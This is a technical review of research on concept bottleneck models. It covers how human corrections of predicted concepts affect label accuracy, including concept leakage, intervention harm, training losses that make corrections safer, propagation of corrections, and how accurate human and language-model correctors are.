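On real data, nobody knows whether a list is complete, so it is hard to tell a missing concept from a poor detector. The benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues removes this difficulty by using a rule they wrote themselves. A program draws 7,680 different robots, which differ in nine body parts, and assigns each to one of two types, Glorp or Drent. The rule first adds up a score:

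score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5.

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. The robot is a Glorp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)), which is close to 0 or 1 for 92 per cent of robots. Someone who knew every feature could therefore label 99 per cent of all robots correctly.

The robots' feet come in ten varieties, five pointy and five flat. The training images contain only six of them, while the test images contain all ten equally often, so 40 per cent of test robots have feet that never appear in training. This imitates the situation of annotators who have to write a concept list from the examples they happen to have.

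The "oracle" list has seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy. The "discovered" list replaces that concept with six narrower ones, one for each foot variety in the training images. When a robot has unfamiliar feet, all six entries are correctly "no", and the list doesn't show whether its feet are pointy.

As noted in the previous section, true corrections raised a plain bottleneck model above the black box's 88 per cent when the model used the oracle list. With the discovered list, they raised it only from 77.6 to 85.7 per cent.

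| Percentage correct after all true corrections | Familiar feet | Unfamiliar feet | All robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle list | 93 | 91 | 92.0 |
| Discovered list | 92 | 77 | 85.7 |
| Highest possible with the discovered list | about 93 | about 77 | about 87 |

The last row follows from the rule, assuming that all combinations of body parts are equally common and that the label predictor receives only true yes/no values. Both lists leave out elbows, so the oracle list is not strictly complete either, and no model restricted to it could exceed about 93 per cent. Leaving out foot shape as well lowers the limit to about 77 per cent, which the corrected model had reached. Better detectors, a better label predictor or more careful corrections could not have brought it level with the black box, because even perfect use of the discovered list would classify only about 87 per cent of the robots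 correctly.

The success with the oracle list also needs qualifying, because the images were only 32 pixels wide and the detectors recognised knees no better than chance. When the program entered the true value for knees, it probably supplied information that the black box could not get from its image either. A clinician would have the same advantage only if they saw a sharper image than the model did.

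Skirzyński and colleagues tested three models that let extra information past the concepts, which might have allowed them to recover the foot shape. None outperformed the black box on the discovered list, even with true corrections. The concept embedding model came closest, at about 88 per cent. Its vectors did contain the foot shape, since a simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat 99 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on familiar feet was right between 30 and 90 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. The model's own label predictor was also trained only on familiar feet, so it made little use of the foot-shape information in the vectors.

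An energy-based model, which uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label, did worse for a different reason. Learning the incomplete list of concepts had made the encoding less useful for predicting the label. When the researchers removed the concept terms from its training, its accuracy before corrections rose by 8 points.

A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model predicts the label from the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposed two such scores, one for each form of leakage, and Skirzyński and colleagues computed them for all four models in a single run. The energy-based model scored almost zero on both. Until someone corrects a concept, however, it predicts the label directly from the image, so there is no reason for its concept scores to carry extra information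 about the label.

### Replacing a model's answers with its own answers

Many developers avoid the cost of annotation by having other models supply the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three such lists on the robots. CLIP labelled the discovered concepts for the first list, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the concepts for the second, and the third consisted of single words ranked by CLIP. The plain bottleneck model in these tests was a "label-free" version, designed to learn its concepts from CLIP without human labels.

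Correcting concepts to their true values made the plain model less accurate. After the program corrected every concept on the robots it selected, the model's accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent with CLIP's labels, from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent with the language model's concepts, and from 74.2 to 68.4 per cent with CLIP's words. The concept embedding model's accuracy hardly changed, mainly because for that model the program selected only about 5 per cent of robots for correction.

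To find out why, the researchers repeated the corrections but entered the model's own answers instead of the true ones. For "square head", they entered "yes" if the detector had returned 0.7 and "no" if it had returned 0.3. Entering "yes" in the first case adds no new information about the head, because that was already the model's answer. If the label predictor used only which concepts are present, the label would stay the same. When accuracy falls, the label predictor must have been using something in the 0.7 that "yes" does not preserve.

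The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for correction.

| Concept list | Plain model, own answers | Plain model, true values | Concept embedding model, own answers | Concept embedding model, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
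| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

On the oracle and discovered lists, the plain model performed no worse when the program entered its own answers, and much better when it entered true values. On the three automated lists, the program's own answers hurt performance about as much as true values did. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depended on leakage, which any correction removes.

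That is the most likely explanation, though other factors can affect the test result. Rounding a score of 0.7 also discards real uncertainty about whether the head is square. The procedure can also give the label predictor unusual inputs. In the label-free model, for example, "yes" becomes the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores, and several such extreme values at once may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data. The concept embedding model lost 16 to 18 points when its own answers were rounded, even on the lists with accurate labels, but using the true values more than recovered that loss. The true values did not recover the loss on the automated lists, which suggests that the label predictor had learned little from the concepts themselves.

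Two real datasets gave similar results. On the Derm7pt skin lesions, the accuracy of a model trained on clinicians' concept labels rose from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent when every concept was corrected. A label-free model started at 69.7, fell to 60.0 after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8. On 25 bird species from CUB, the label-free model started at 84.8 per cent, against 39.6 for a model trained on human labels. With every concept corrected, the label-free model fell to 44.5 and the other rose to 70.6. The bird result comes from a single run, and the human labels were the raw, noisy ones, which probably lowered the second model's starting accuracy. Still, anyone choosing between the two by uncorrected accuracy would have picked the model that corrections made less accurate.

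Mahinpei and colleagues suggested in 2021 that if a label predictor does better with the detector's scores than with plain yes/no values, the list of concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse. In that case, they wrote, a domain expert should help revise it. A developer can run this comparison before asking clinicians to make any corrections.

### Why some leakage may be worth keeping

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that efforts to prevent leakage have gone too far. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model can be accurate only if the missing information reaches the label predictor some other way. The paper grants that leakage can make a model unresponsive to corrections, but argues that this is avoidable and that a "benign" form of leakage supplies the missing information while leaving the concepts correctable.

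To define benign leakage, the paper divides each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into the part that a correction overwrites, called Aᵢ here, and a residual part Rᵢ that the correction does not change. R stands for all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i means "all except concept i". Benign leakage must meet two conditions.

The residual R is sufficient if, given the true concepts C, it contains about as much information about the label Y as the input X does, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). For example, if a lesion classifier's concept list omits the blue-white veil, and the veil adds information about the label, the residual must contain that information.

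The localisation condition is I(Y; Aᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). It requires that the part of the representation a correction overwrites add about as much information about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. If the residual also recorded the streaks, the streaks entry would add little, and the condition would be violated.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the label error after every listed concept has been set to its true value:

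L_int = average of L(f(g(x with all concepts set to c)), y).

With the true concepts supplied, the model can reduce this error further only by putting the missing information in the residual. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising I(Y; R | C). It has no such proof for localisation, but conjectures that networks tend towards the simpler solution of reading each concept from the place where corrections appear instead of storing a second copy elsewhere.

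The main test used the bird data with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A plain bottleneck model with independently trained parts identified 47.6 per cent of birds correctly. A second model, which had 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concepts and was trained with a heavy weight on L_int, reached 73.3 per cent. It also did better than the plain model when concepts were corrected, and it predicted the concepts almost as well, with an AUC of 93.7 per cent against 93.9. For each species, the researcher compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two plain models shared when trained from different random starts. Without L_int, the overlap dropped to 2.0.

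These results are good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence of what a person learns from the concept list. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the larger model was right where the plain one was wrong, and a person who read its 22 concepts often could not have told what made the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage explains no more and gives worse answers. That reply is strong for someone who wants the best label, but weaker for a clinician who wants to know when to distrust a label, because a plain model that lacks the decisive feature cannot use an unseen cue in its place. The paper accepts that leakage may make it easier for a model to rely on accidental cues, but sets this aside as a general problem with neural networks.

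It also says that the two conditions alone do not make a model correctable, because they describe only the information in the representation, not how the label predictor uses it. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved that true corrections can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

Leaked information can also keep corrections from working fully when inputs change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to images and then corrected every concept to its true value. The plain bottleneck model became as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its label predictor now received the same values for both. The concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy images, because its vectors still carried image details that the noise had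 distorted. Yet corrections ought to be most useful in cases like this, such as when an X-ray is too noisy for the model but a radiologist can still read it.

The proposed remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus a residual taken from the image, and multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted concept probability p. At p = 0.5 the entropy is one bit, so the residual disappears, while near 0 or 1 it is kept almost in full. The method works to the extent that p moves toward 0.5 on unfamiliar images, which it usually did in the reported tests. If the prediction for an unfamiliar image is wrong but p is still near 0 or 1, the residual stays in.

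## Whether a correct correction improves the prediction

When every correction is true, each corrected concept should make the label more accurate, or at least no less accurate. This mostly held in the first experiments with deep networks, but some models gained little and one became less accurate.

### Early results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as joint-space narrowing. A program then replaced the predicted concept values with those radiologists had recorded, in a fixed order that the researchers had chosen using separate data. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from a little over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, and similar networks grade about as well as individual radiologists do. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist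 working with such a model might grade more accurately than either alone, but they said only careful human studies could settle the question.

How much a model gained from corrections depended on its training. Before any corrections, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once the program had replaced all ten concepts. Its label predictor was the only one trained on true concept values, the kind that corrections supply.

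One jointly trained model made slightly worse predictions when the program entered true concept values. Koh and colleagues had given the concept labels very little weight in its training (λ = 0.01), so the numbers in its middle layer did not match the concepts they were named after. A true value for "bone spur" was therefore unlike the values the label predictor had received in training.

Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that predicted labels with a linear model, even with independent training. The models had been about equally accurate before any corrections, and the researchers wrote that they did not know why the gains differed. They concluded that a developer cannot use a model's accuracy on labels and concepts together to predict how much the model will gain from corrections.

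On the bird photographs, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts. It chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. Here too, the model that was most accurate without corrections did not improve the most with them. The usual joint model misidentified 19.9 per cent of birds before correction. A version whose label predictor received probabilities instead of unbounded scores misidentified 22.4 per cent, but it improved more when corrected.

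### A larger test on ImageNet

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their model converts both the photograph and the name of each class into scores on the same list of concepts. It chooses the class whose scores best match those of the photograph, counting only the five concepts that contribute most to each match. To simulate corrections, a program added a fixed amount to the score of every concept marked as present in the photograph and left the other scores unchanged.

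Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. The corrections fixed 41 per cent of the model's errors and made 2.7 per cent of its correct answers wrong. On the bird data, accuracy rose from 76.46 to 83.16 per cent. The corrections there fixed 61 per cent of the errors but made 9.9 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Adding larger amounts to the scores did much more damage.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the concept labels so that they no longer matched the model's concepts, but kept the number of raised scores the same for each photograph. Accuracy fell to 81.08 per cent on ImageNet and 53.54 per cent on the birds. The improvement therefore depended on raising the scores of the right concepts.

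However, the control does not rule out the possibility that the corrections helped by hinting at the true class. The concept labels came from an object detector, which searched each training photograph only for concepts on the list for its true class. If a photograph of a goldfish also showed a beer glass, the detector would look for orange fins but not for a glass handle. If the researchers labelled the test photographs in the same way, each correction also gave the model a hint about the answer, and shuffling the labels would have removed that hint along with the information about the concepts.

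Another result in the paper suggests that such a hint improves accuracy a lot. When Shi and colleagues removed every concept that the detector had not searched for, and corrected nothing, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91 to 86.46 per cent, almost as much as with the corrections. They present this as a diagnostic check because it uses information about how the photographs were annotated. A person who entered only what they could see in a photograph might therefore improve accuracy much less than the reported corrections did. In an audit, people also judged that about 9 per cent of the concepts that the detector had marked as present were not visible, so some of the corrections assumed to be true were false.

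### Intervention harm

True corrections spoiled some correct answers even in this successful test. Verghese and colleagues give a way to measure whether a set of corrections does more harm than good on average. Let S be the set of concepts to correct, and let R_S be the model's average prediction error after those concepts receive their true values, with everything else in the model unchanged. R_∅ is the average error without corrections. The intervention harm is the difference:

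η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

Correcting S is harmful if η(S) is above zero and safe otherwise. The harm is partial harm if S leaves out at least one of the listed concepts and endpoint harm if S contains them all. Partial harm matters more in practice, since nobody is likely to check every concept in a list of a hundred.

A constructed lesion classifier shows how partial harm can arise. Suppose that a lesion is a melanoma only if it has both streaks (A) and irregular dots (B), and that the label predictor computes

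logit = 2A + 2B − 3.

With true values, this always gives the right label. One benign lesion has streaks but no irregular dots, so its true values are (1, 0). The detector misclassifies the streaks as dots and returns (0, 1).

| Concepts corrected | Values (A, B) | Logit | Melanoma probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | Benign, right |
| Streaks only | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.73 | Melanoma, wrong |
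| Dots only | (0, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | Benign, right |
| Both | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.27 | Benign, right |

The detector's two errors cancelled out, so when a clinician corrects only the streaks, nothing offsets the other error. This happens even though the concept list is complete and nothing has leaked into the scores. Retraining the label predictor would not help. After the correction, its input is (1, 1), the same as for a real melanoma, so any change that led it to classify this lesion as benign would do the same for the melanoma.

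Whether correcting the streaks counts as harmful depends on how common such lesions are, because η is an average. Suppose one lesion in ten is like this one and the detector is right about the rest. The usual error measure for probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. By this measure, correcting the streaks raises the error on each of these lesions from 0.31 to 1.31, so η(streaks) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Correcting both concepts leaves the error at 0.31, so there is partial harm without endpoint harm. If the clinician corrects only the dots, η is about −0.03, a small benefit.

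Accuracy also dipped after the first few true corrections in the robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues. On the list with the missing foot-shape concept, a probabilistic concept model was 86.1 per cent accurate without corrections, 83.3 per cent after up to three per robot, and 86.1 per cent again after all of them. In this model, a correction replaces a vector computed from the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". If the detector has never learned to recognise a concept, the two fixed vectors are nearly identical, so the correction discards the information in the image vector and adds almost none. On the oracle list, the energy-based model fell from 87.3 to 85.0 per cent after at most one correction, but reached 91.0 per cent when the program could correct everything.

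### How a true correction can make a small error large

A correction can also worsen the predictions of models with a residual pathway, because it changes the concepts but not the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage were meant to prevent such problems. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain whatever the concept list lacks, and localisation requires the information about each concept to stay in its own entry. Verghese and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, while a true correction raises the average squared error by any chosen amount.

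Their proof uses a very small example. Two independent fair coin flips, C and U, determine the label:

Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1.

C is the only listed concept, and U is a factor that the list omits. The detector's output Ĉ is wrong with a small probability p. The residual Z must supply U, but it does so indirectly, with a value of 0 if U equals Ĉ and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can compute U from Z and the concept value it receives, and it then adds U to that concept value to get the label.

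Take b = 10 and a case in which C is 1 and U is 0, so the true label is 1. Correcting the detector's mistake has the following effect:

1. The detector wrongly returns Ĉ = 0. Since U is also 0, the residual is Z = 0, which stands for "same".
2. The label predictor receives a concept value of 0 and "same", so it infers that U is 0. It predicts 0, which is off by 1.
3. A person corrects the concept to 1. The residual still stands for "same", because nothing has recomputed it.
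4. The label predictor now infers that U is 1 and predicts 1 + 10 = 11, which is off by 10.

Cases in which the detector was right do not change. The average squared error is therefore p before the correction and b²p after it, which makes the harm

η = (b² − 1)p.

With p = 0.01, the error goes from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly, because Ĉ adds one bit of information about the label to what Z contains, just as the true C does by itself. Sufficiency fails only slightly. Someone who knows the true C can read U from Z except when the detector has made a mistake, and the missing information is

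−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

or about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A smaller p brings this closer to zero, and a large enough b then makes the harm exceed any chosen limit.

Although the harm can be any amount, increasing b also increases the scale of the label. The variance of Y is (1 + b²)/4, so the harm is always less than 4p times the variance, or less than 4 per cent of it in this example. The same 1 per cent of cases are wrong before and after the correction, but the correction makes their errors ten times larger. The theorem doesn't show that correcting concepts can ruin most of the predictions of a model whose leakage is nearly benign.

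It does show that developers cannot treat the two conditions as a guarantee. The indirect residual is contrived, but ordinary training does little to discourage something similar. The detector and the residual take the same image as input, and the label predictor normally receives their outputs together. The predictor can learn to rely on patterns between the two outputs, including patterns in the detector's mistakes, and correcting the detector's output breaks those patterns.

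### Training for corrections one at a time

Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term, L_int, penalises label errors after every listed concept has received its true value. This discourages endpoint harm but places no direct restriction on what happens after two corrections out of fifty. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that increases the error:

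L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it).

During training, a program randomly picks how many concepts have already been corrected, which ones they are, and which comes next. The penalty is the amount by which the next correction raises the error, or zero if the error falls. In the constructed lesion example, correcting the streaks first would raise the error from 0.31 to 1.31, for a penalty of 1. Correcting the dots first would bring no penalty, but then correcting the streaks would raise the error from 0.05 back to 0.31, for a penalty of 0.26. The monotonic loss is therefore stricter than the definition of harm, because it penalizes the second correction even though the error only returns to its starting value.

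The penalty changes only the label predictor and the residual pathway. Verghese and colleagues block it from changing the concept predictions directly, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty by predicting concepts less faithfully.

They first tried the two losses on artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and fifteen unlisted ones, testing all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five. Without either loss, 84 per cent of the orders were harmful. The endpoint loss made full correction beneficial on average, but partial correction could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the worst of that harm by up to 99.7 per cent. The monotonic loss alone was less effective at preventing harm from full correction, so they recommend using both.

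They then drew up 80 different lists of 50 attributes for the CUB bird photographs and trained three models on each list, all with a residual pathway. One model used neither loss, one used the endpoint loss, and one used both. The researchers tested every model with 512 random orders of correction and recorded the average error at each step.

Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the error by 0.0198 on average. With the endpoint loss, correcting them all reduced the error by 0.0019, but 91.2 per cent of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4 per cent. The worst partial harm found in each model fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004.

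These harms are very small. An order counted as harmful if the error rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate step. A rise of 0.0054 corresponds to a drop of about half a per cent in the typical probability given to the right species, for example from 0.700 to 0.696. With both losses, the worst drop was about 0.04 per cent. The endpoint harm in the untreated models was about 2 per cent. The drop may have been much larger for individual photographs, because each figure is an average over 2,374 test photographs.

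The benefits were just as small. With the endpoint loss, fifty corrections raised the typical probability of the right species by about 0.2 per cent, whereas two corrections in the X-ray experiment removed roughly a quarter of the error. The concept lists may be one reason. Using a simple linear classifier, the researchers estimated that the attributes left between 60 and 86 per cent of the uncertainty about the species unexplained. The models probably got most of their information from the residual pathway, which corrections don't change. The corrections also used the raw attributes of each photograph as the "true" values, including the crowdworkers' mistakes.

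A label predictor that ignored the concepts would have a monotonic loss of zero, because correcting its concepts would never change its prediction. A low loss therefore does not show that corrections are useful, and developers who use this loss need to check that corrections still improve the prediction.

The two losses reduced performance only slightly in other respects. All three versions identified about 78 per cent of the birds before any corrections. The endpoint loss made concept predictions somewhat less accurate, raising the mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156, and the monotonic loss brought it back to 0.146. In both the artificial data and the bird data, harm was more common when the listed concepts explained less of the label. In the artificial data, the size of the worst partial harm was not related to how much of the label the concepts explained.

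### Inputs unlike the training data

Since η is an average over a particular collection of inputs, corrections that are safe on one hospital's X-rays may not be safe on another's. One reason is noise, which can distort the information that bypasses the concepts in some models, and correcting the concepts does not repair that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such cases, which they call bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible prediction from those concepts alone, since otherwise ignoring the image would give better predictions. For example, if a clinician has confirmed streaks and irregular dots on a blurred photograph, the model should be at least as accurate as a prediction based only on how often lesions with both features are melanomas.

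The researchers tested the standard by adding random black and white specks to the test images. Among the models that pass extra information around the concepts, only their own MixCEM usually met it. On a set of animal photographs, with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 per cent higher than the ordinary concept embedding model's. MixCEM fell below the standard on a set of everyday images whose concept labels came from CLIP, and briefly on a set of faces. The researchers attribute both failures to unreliable concept labels.

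A change of background can have a similar effect to noise. Koh and colleagues made a version of the bird data in which each species appears against one kind of scenery in training and another in the test. A robin might always have sky behind it in training and grass in the test. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this data with a reduced concept list and corrected every concept. MixCEM was then over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained specifically to respond to corrections. IntCEM's vectors had presumably retained information about the scenery, which pointed to the wrong species in the test.

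When the list of concepts was incomplete, corrections did not always restore MixCEM's accuracy on distorted images to the level it reached on clean ones. If an image is too poor for the person to make out a concept, they cannot correct it, and the distorted information attached to that concept may remain.

### A weight that cancels the correction

A correction also has no effect if the label predictor gives the concept no weight. Developers can cause this by accident when they build expert knowledge into a model. For example, they might require that streaks never count against melanoma, which prevents the weight for streaks from being negative but still allows it to be zero.

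Skirzyński and colleagues tested what happens when such a rule is wrong. In their robot task, knees count against a robot being a Glorp, but the researchers required the weight for knees to be zero or positive, and training set it to zero. A developer could plausibly make the same choice, since robots of both types have knees and the detector recognised knees no better than chance.

The usual checks would not have revealed a problem. The constrained model was slightly less accurate in training (91.5 per cent against 93.0). On test images, before any corrections, it was more accurate than the unconstrained model because it no longer used the detector's guesses about knees. But correcting every concept to its true value improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate.

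Correcting knees was so valuable because the detector was weak at recognising them. A developer who chooses weights by the accuracy of the uncorrected model will tend to give less weight to the concepts that the detector gets wrong, which are the ones a person could most usefully supply. This may also partly explain why the independently trained X-ray model gained the most from full correction. Its label predictor was not trained on the detector's mistakes, so training did not lead it to give less weight to the concepts that the detector recognised poorly.

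### Passing a correction on to related concepts

In the constructed lesion example, correcting the value for streaks made the prediction worse because the value for dots was still wrong. A model could avoid this by using the first correction to revise its estimate of the second concept. Koh and colleagues did a simple version of this with the birds. Their program corrected all the entries for wing colour together, since a person who says the wing is red is also saying it isn't black.

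Most related concepts predict each other only imperfectly. Birds with grey wings usually, but not always, have grey tails. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, point out that many concept models predict each concept separately, without using such tendencies. They propose using the concepts a person has supplied to fill in those the model predicts with low confidence. Verghese and colleagues mention two other methods from 2024 that propagate corrections, by Vandenhirtz and colleagues and by Singhi and colleagues.

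A simple calculation with the lesion example can show how propagation works, though it is not the algorithm used in any of these papers. Suppose half of all lesions have irregular dots, but only one in ten lesions with streaks has them. The detector gives streaks a probability of 0 and dots a probability of 0.6. A clinician then corrects the probability of streaks to 1.

Without propagation, the logit becomes 2 + 1.2 − 3 = 0.2, and the label wrongly changes to melanoma. With propagation, the model lowers the probability of dots, because dots are unusual on a lesion with streaks. The detector's probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds of dots are even overall but 1 to 9 among lesions with streaks, so the model divides the detector's odds by 9, giving 1 to 6, or a probability of about 0.14. The logit is now 2 + 0.29 − 3 = −0.71, and the label stays benign after a single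 correction.

If these probabilities are right, the model will be correct about six of seven such lesions. The seventh has both streaks and dots, which makes it a melanoma, but the model now classifies it as benign. Without propagation, the correction would have produced the right label for that lesion. Propagation saves the clinician work by changing entries she has not checked, but it makes its mistakes on unusual combinations of features, which may be the cases that matter most in medicine.

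It also requires a reliable record of which concepts go together, and a trained model may not provide one. Raman and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in which each digit always has the same colour, so the vectors for "2" and "the colour of 2" should be close to each other. In concept embedding models, the closest vector was the wrong one for 13 per cent of the concepts, while TCAV's vectors matched every pair. But on bird photographs and simple drawn shapes, both methods found noticeably different relationships when the researchers retrained the models. Counting how often the concept labels occurred together in the data gave more consistent results.

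Raman and colleagues report that using such relationships made corrections more effective, and they support this with a theoretical argument and experiments. The size of the benefit should depend on how closely the concepts are related. In the drawn shapes, they were only weakly related, so knowing one gave little information about the others. In the standard bird data, all birds of a species share the same concept values, so a few corrections can reveal most of the other values, and propagation may look more reliable than it would be on individual birds.

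Passing corrections on to other named concepts does not update a residual pathway. In the coin-flip example, the person had already corrected the only named concept, and the error came from a residual that still referred to the detector's old answer.

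## Whether the person judges the concept better than the model

In the experiments so far, a program usually entered the true concept values. But a clinician looking for streaks will sometimes miss real ones or see some that aren't there.

### Who is right when they disagree

When the clinician and the detector disagree about a yes/no concept, exactly one of them is right, so her corrections fix more errors than they introduce only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements she acts on. How often she is right in these cases depends on the detector's accuracy as well as her own.

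Let h be her accuracy on the concept and d the detector's, after rounding its probability to yes or no. Suppose that their errors are independent. She is then right and the detector wrong with probability h(1 − d), and the reverse happens with probability d(1 − h). The share of disagreements in which she is right is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + d(1 − h)].

The table applies this to a clinician who is 80 per cent accurate, working with a good detector and with a poor one.

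| Per 100 lesions | Detector 90% accurate | Detector 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 26 | 47 |
| Clinician right | 8 | 36 |
| Detector right | 18 | 11 |
| Share in which the clinician is right | 31% | 77% |
| Correct entries if she always overrules | 80 | 80 |

If she overrules the detector whenever they disagree, the entries become exactly as accurate as she is. This leaves 10 fewer correct entries with the good detector and 25 more with the poor one. Always overruling therefore improves the entries only if she is more accurate than the detector. This holds whether or not their errors are independent, because the share of entries where only she is right, minus the share where only the detector is right, always equals h − d.

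How much a less accurate person can contribute depends on how often they make the same errors as the model. Suppose the 90 per cent detector fails only on blurred images that the clinician also misjudges. The two then disagree on 10 lesions in 100, and she is wrong about all of them.

The clinician can improve the entries by overruling the detector only when she feels sure. Suppose she feels sure about 60 of the 100 lesions and is right about 57 of those, but is right about only 23 of the other 40. Her overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. If the detector is right 90 per cent of the time in both groups, 57 + 36 = 93 entries are correct, more than either achieves alone. The benefit disappears if the lesions she finds easy are also easy for the detector. If it gets 58 of those 60 right, her corrections result in one fewer correct entry.

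### From the concept to the label

A more accurate concept list can still produce less accurate labels, because errors in some concepts change the label more often than errors in others. In the lesion classifier from the first section, the weights were 2.5 for streaks, 1.5 for dots and −1 for a regular network, with a constant of −2. If true values always give the right label, a wrong streaks entry makes the label wrong in three of the four combinations of dots and regular network. A wrong network entry does so in only one of the four combinations of streaks and dots.

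Suppose that, per 100 lesions, a clinician corrects ten network entries and makes five correct streaks entries wrong. The list then has five fewer errors. But if all combinations are equally common and the other entries are right, she has corrected about 2.5 labels and made about 3.75 wrong.

For someone who checks one concept on every case, a rough rule is

change in label accuracy ≈ (h − d) × s,

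where s is the share of cases in which that entry decides the label. A large weight tends to make s large. The rule is only approximate, since it assumes that the other entries are right and that neither the person nor the detector does unusually badly on the cases where the entry matters.

### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

Skirzyński and colleagues compared two sources of imperfect corrections on their robot task. The "expert" was a program that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time on every concept. The other was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which received a larger image of each robot than the concept detectors did and also answered about 80 per cent of the concept questions correctly. Across the oracle and discovered concept lists, the expert's answers gave the plain bottleneck model 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language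 model's answers gave it 11 per cent.

The difference came mainly from knees, the concept that needed correction most often, although it has the smallest weight on the oracle list. The expert was right about knees 80 per cent of the time, while the language model was right only half the time, no better than the detector.

To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees and changed nothing else. The table shows the plain model's accuracy on the oracle list, where it started at 84.5 per cent.

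| Source of the answers | Up to one correction | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Simulated expert | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0 | 83.6 | 84.0 |

After the exchange, each corrector had almost exactly the accuracy the other had before. Exchanging their answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The rough rule also fits well. On knees, h − d is about 0.3 for the expert and 0.5 for true values, so the expert should achieve about 60 per cent of the gain from true values. With at most one correction per robot, the expert gained 4.1 points and true values gained 7.3, so the expert achieved 56 per cent.

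Exchanging the answers on knees had a less clear effect on the discovered list. With up to three corrections, the language model reached 80.7 per cent with its own answers and 80.8 per cent with the expert's answers on knees, while the expert reached 81.8 per cent. The answers on knees therefore don't explain the whole difference on that list.

The benefit from the expert's corrections was greatest with one correction, at 4.1 points, and fell to 1.5 points with all of them. Correcting with the true values instead caused no such decline. For the concepts corrected after knees, the expert was probably overruling detectors that were more than 80 per cent accurate.

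None of this shows that human experts are better correctors than language models. The simulated expert made mistakes evenly across all concepts, but real people probably make more mistakes on features that are hard to see, as the language model did. A hospital deciding whether its clinicians should correct a model therefore has to measure the accuracy of both the clinicians and the detector on each concept.

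### Entering a probability instead of yes or no

People often know when they are unsure. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people can tell the model about their uncertainty in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. Since the label predictor accepts any number between 0 and 1, a person can enter a probability. In the lesion example, a clinician who is certain that streaks are present enters 1, which raises the melanoma probability from 0.44 to 0.85. If she enters 0.7 instead, it rises to 0.73.

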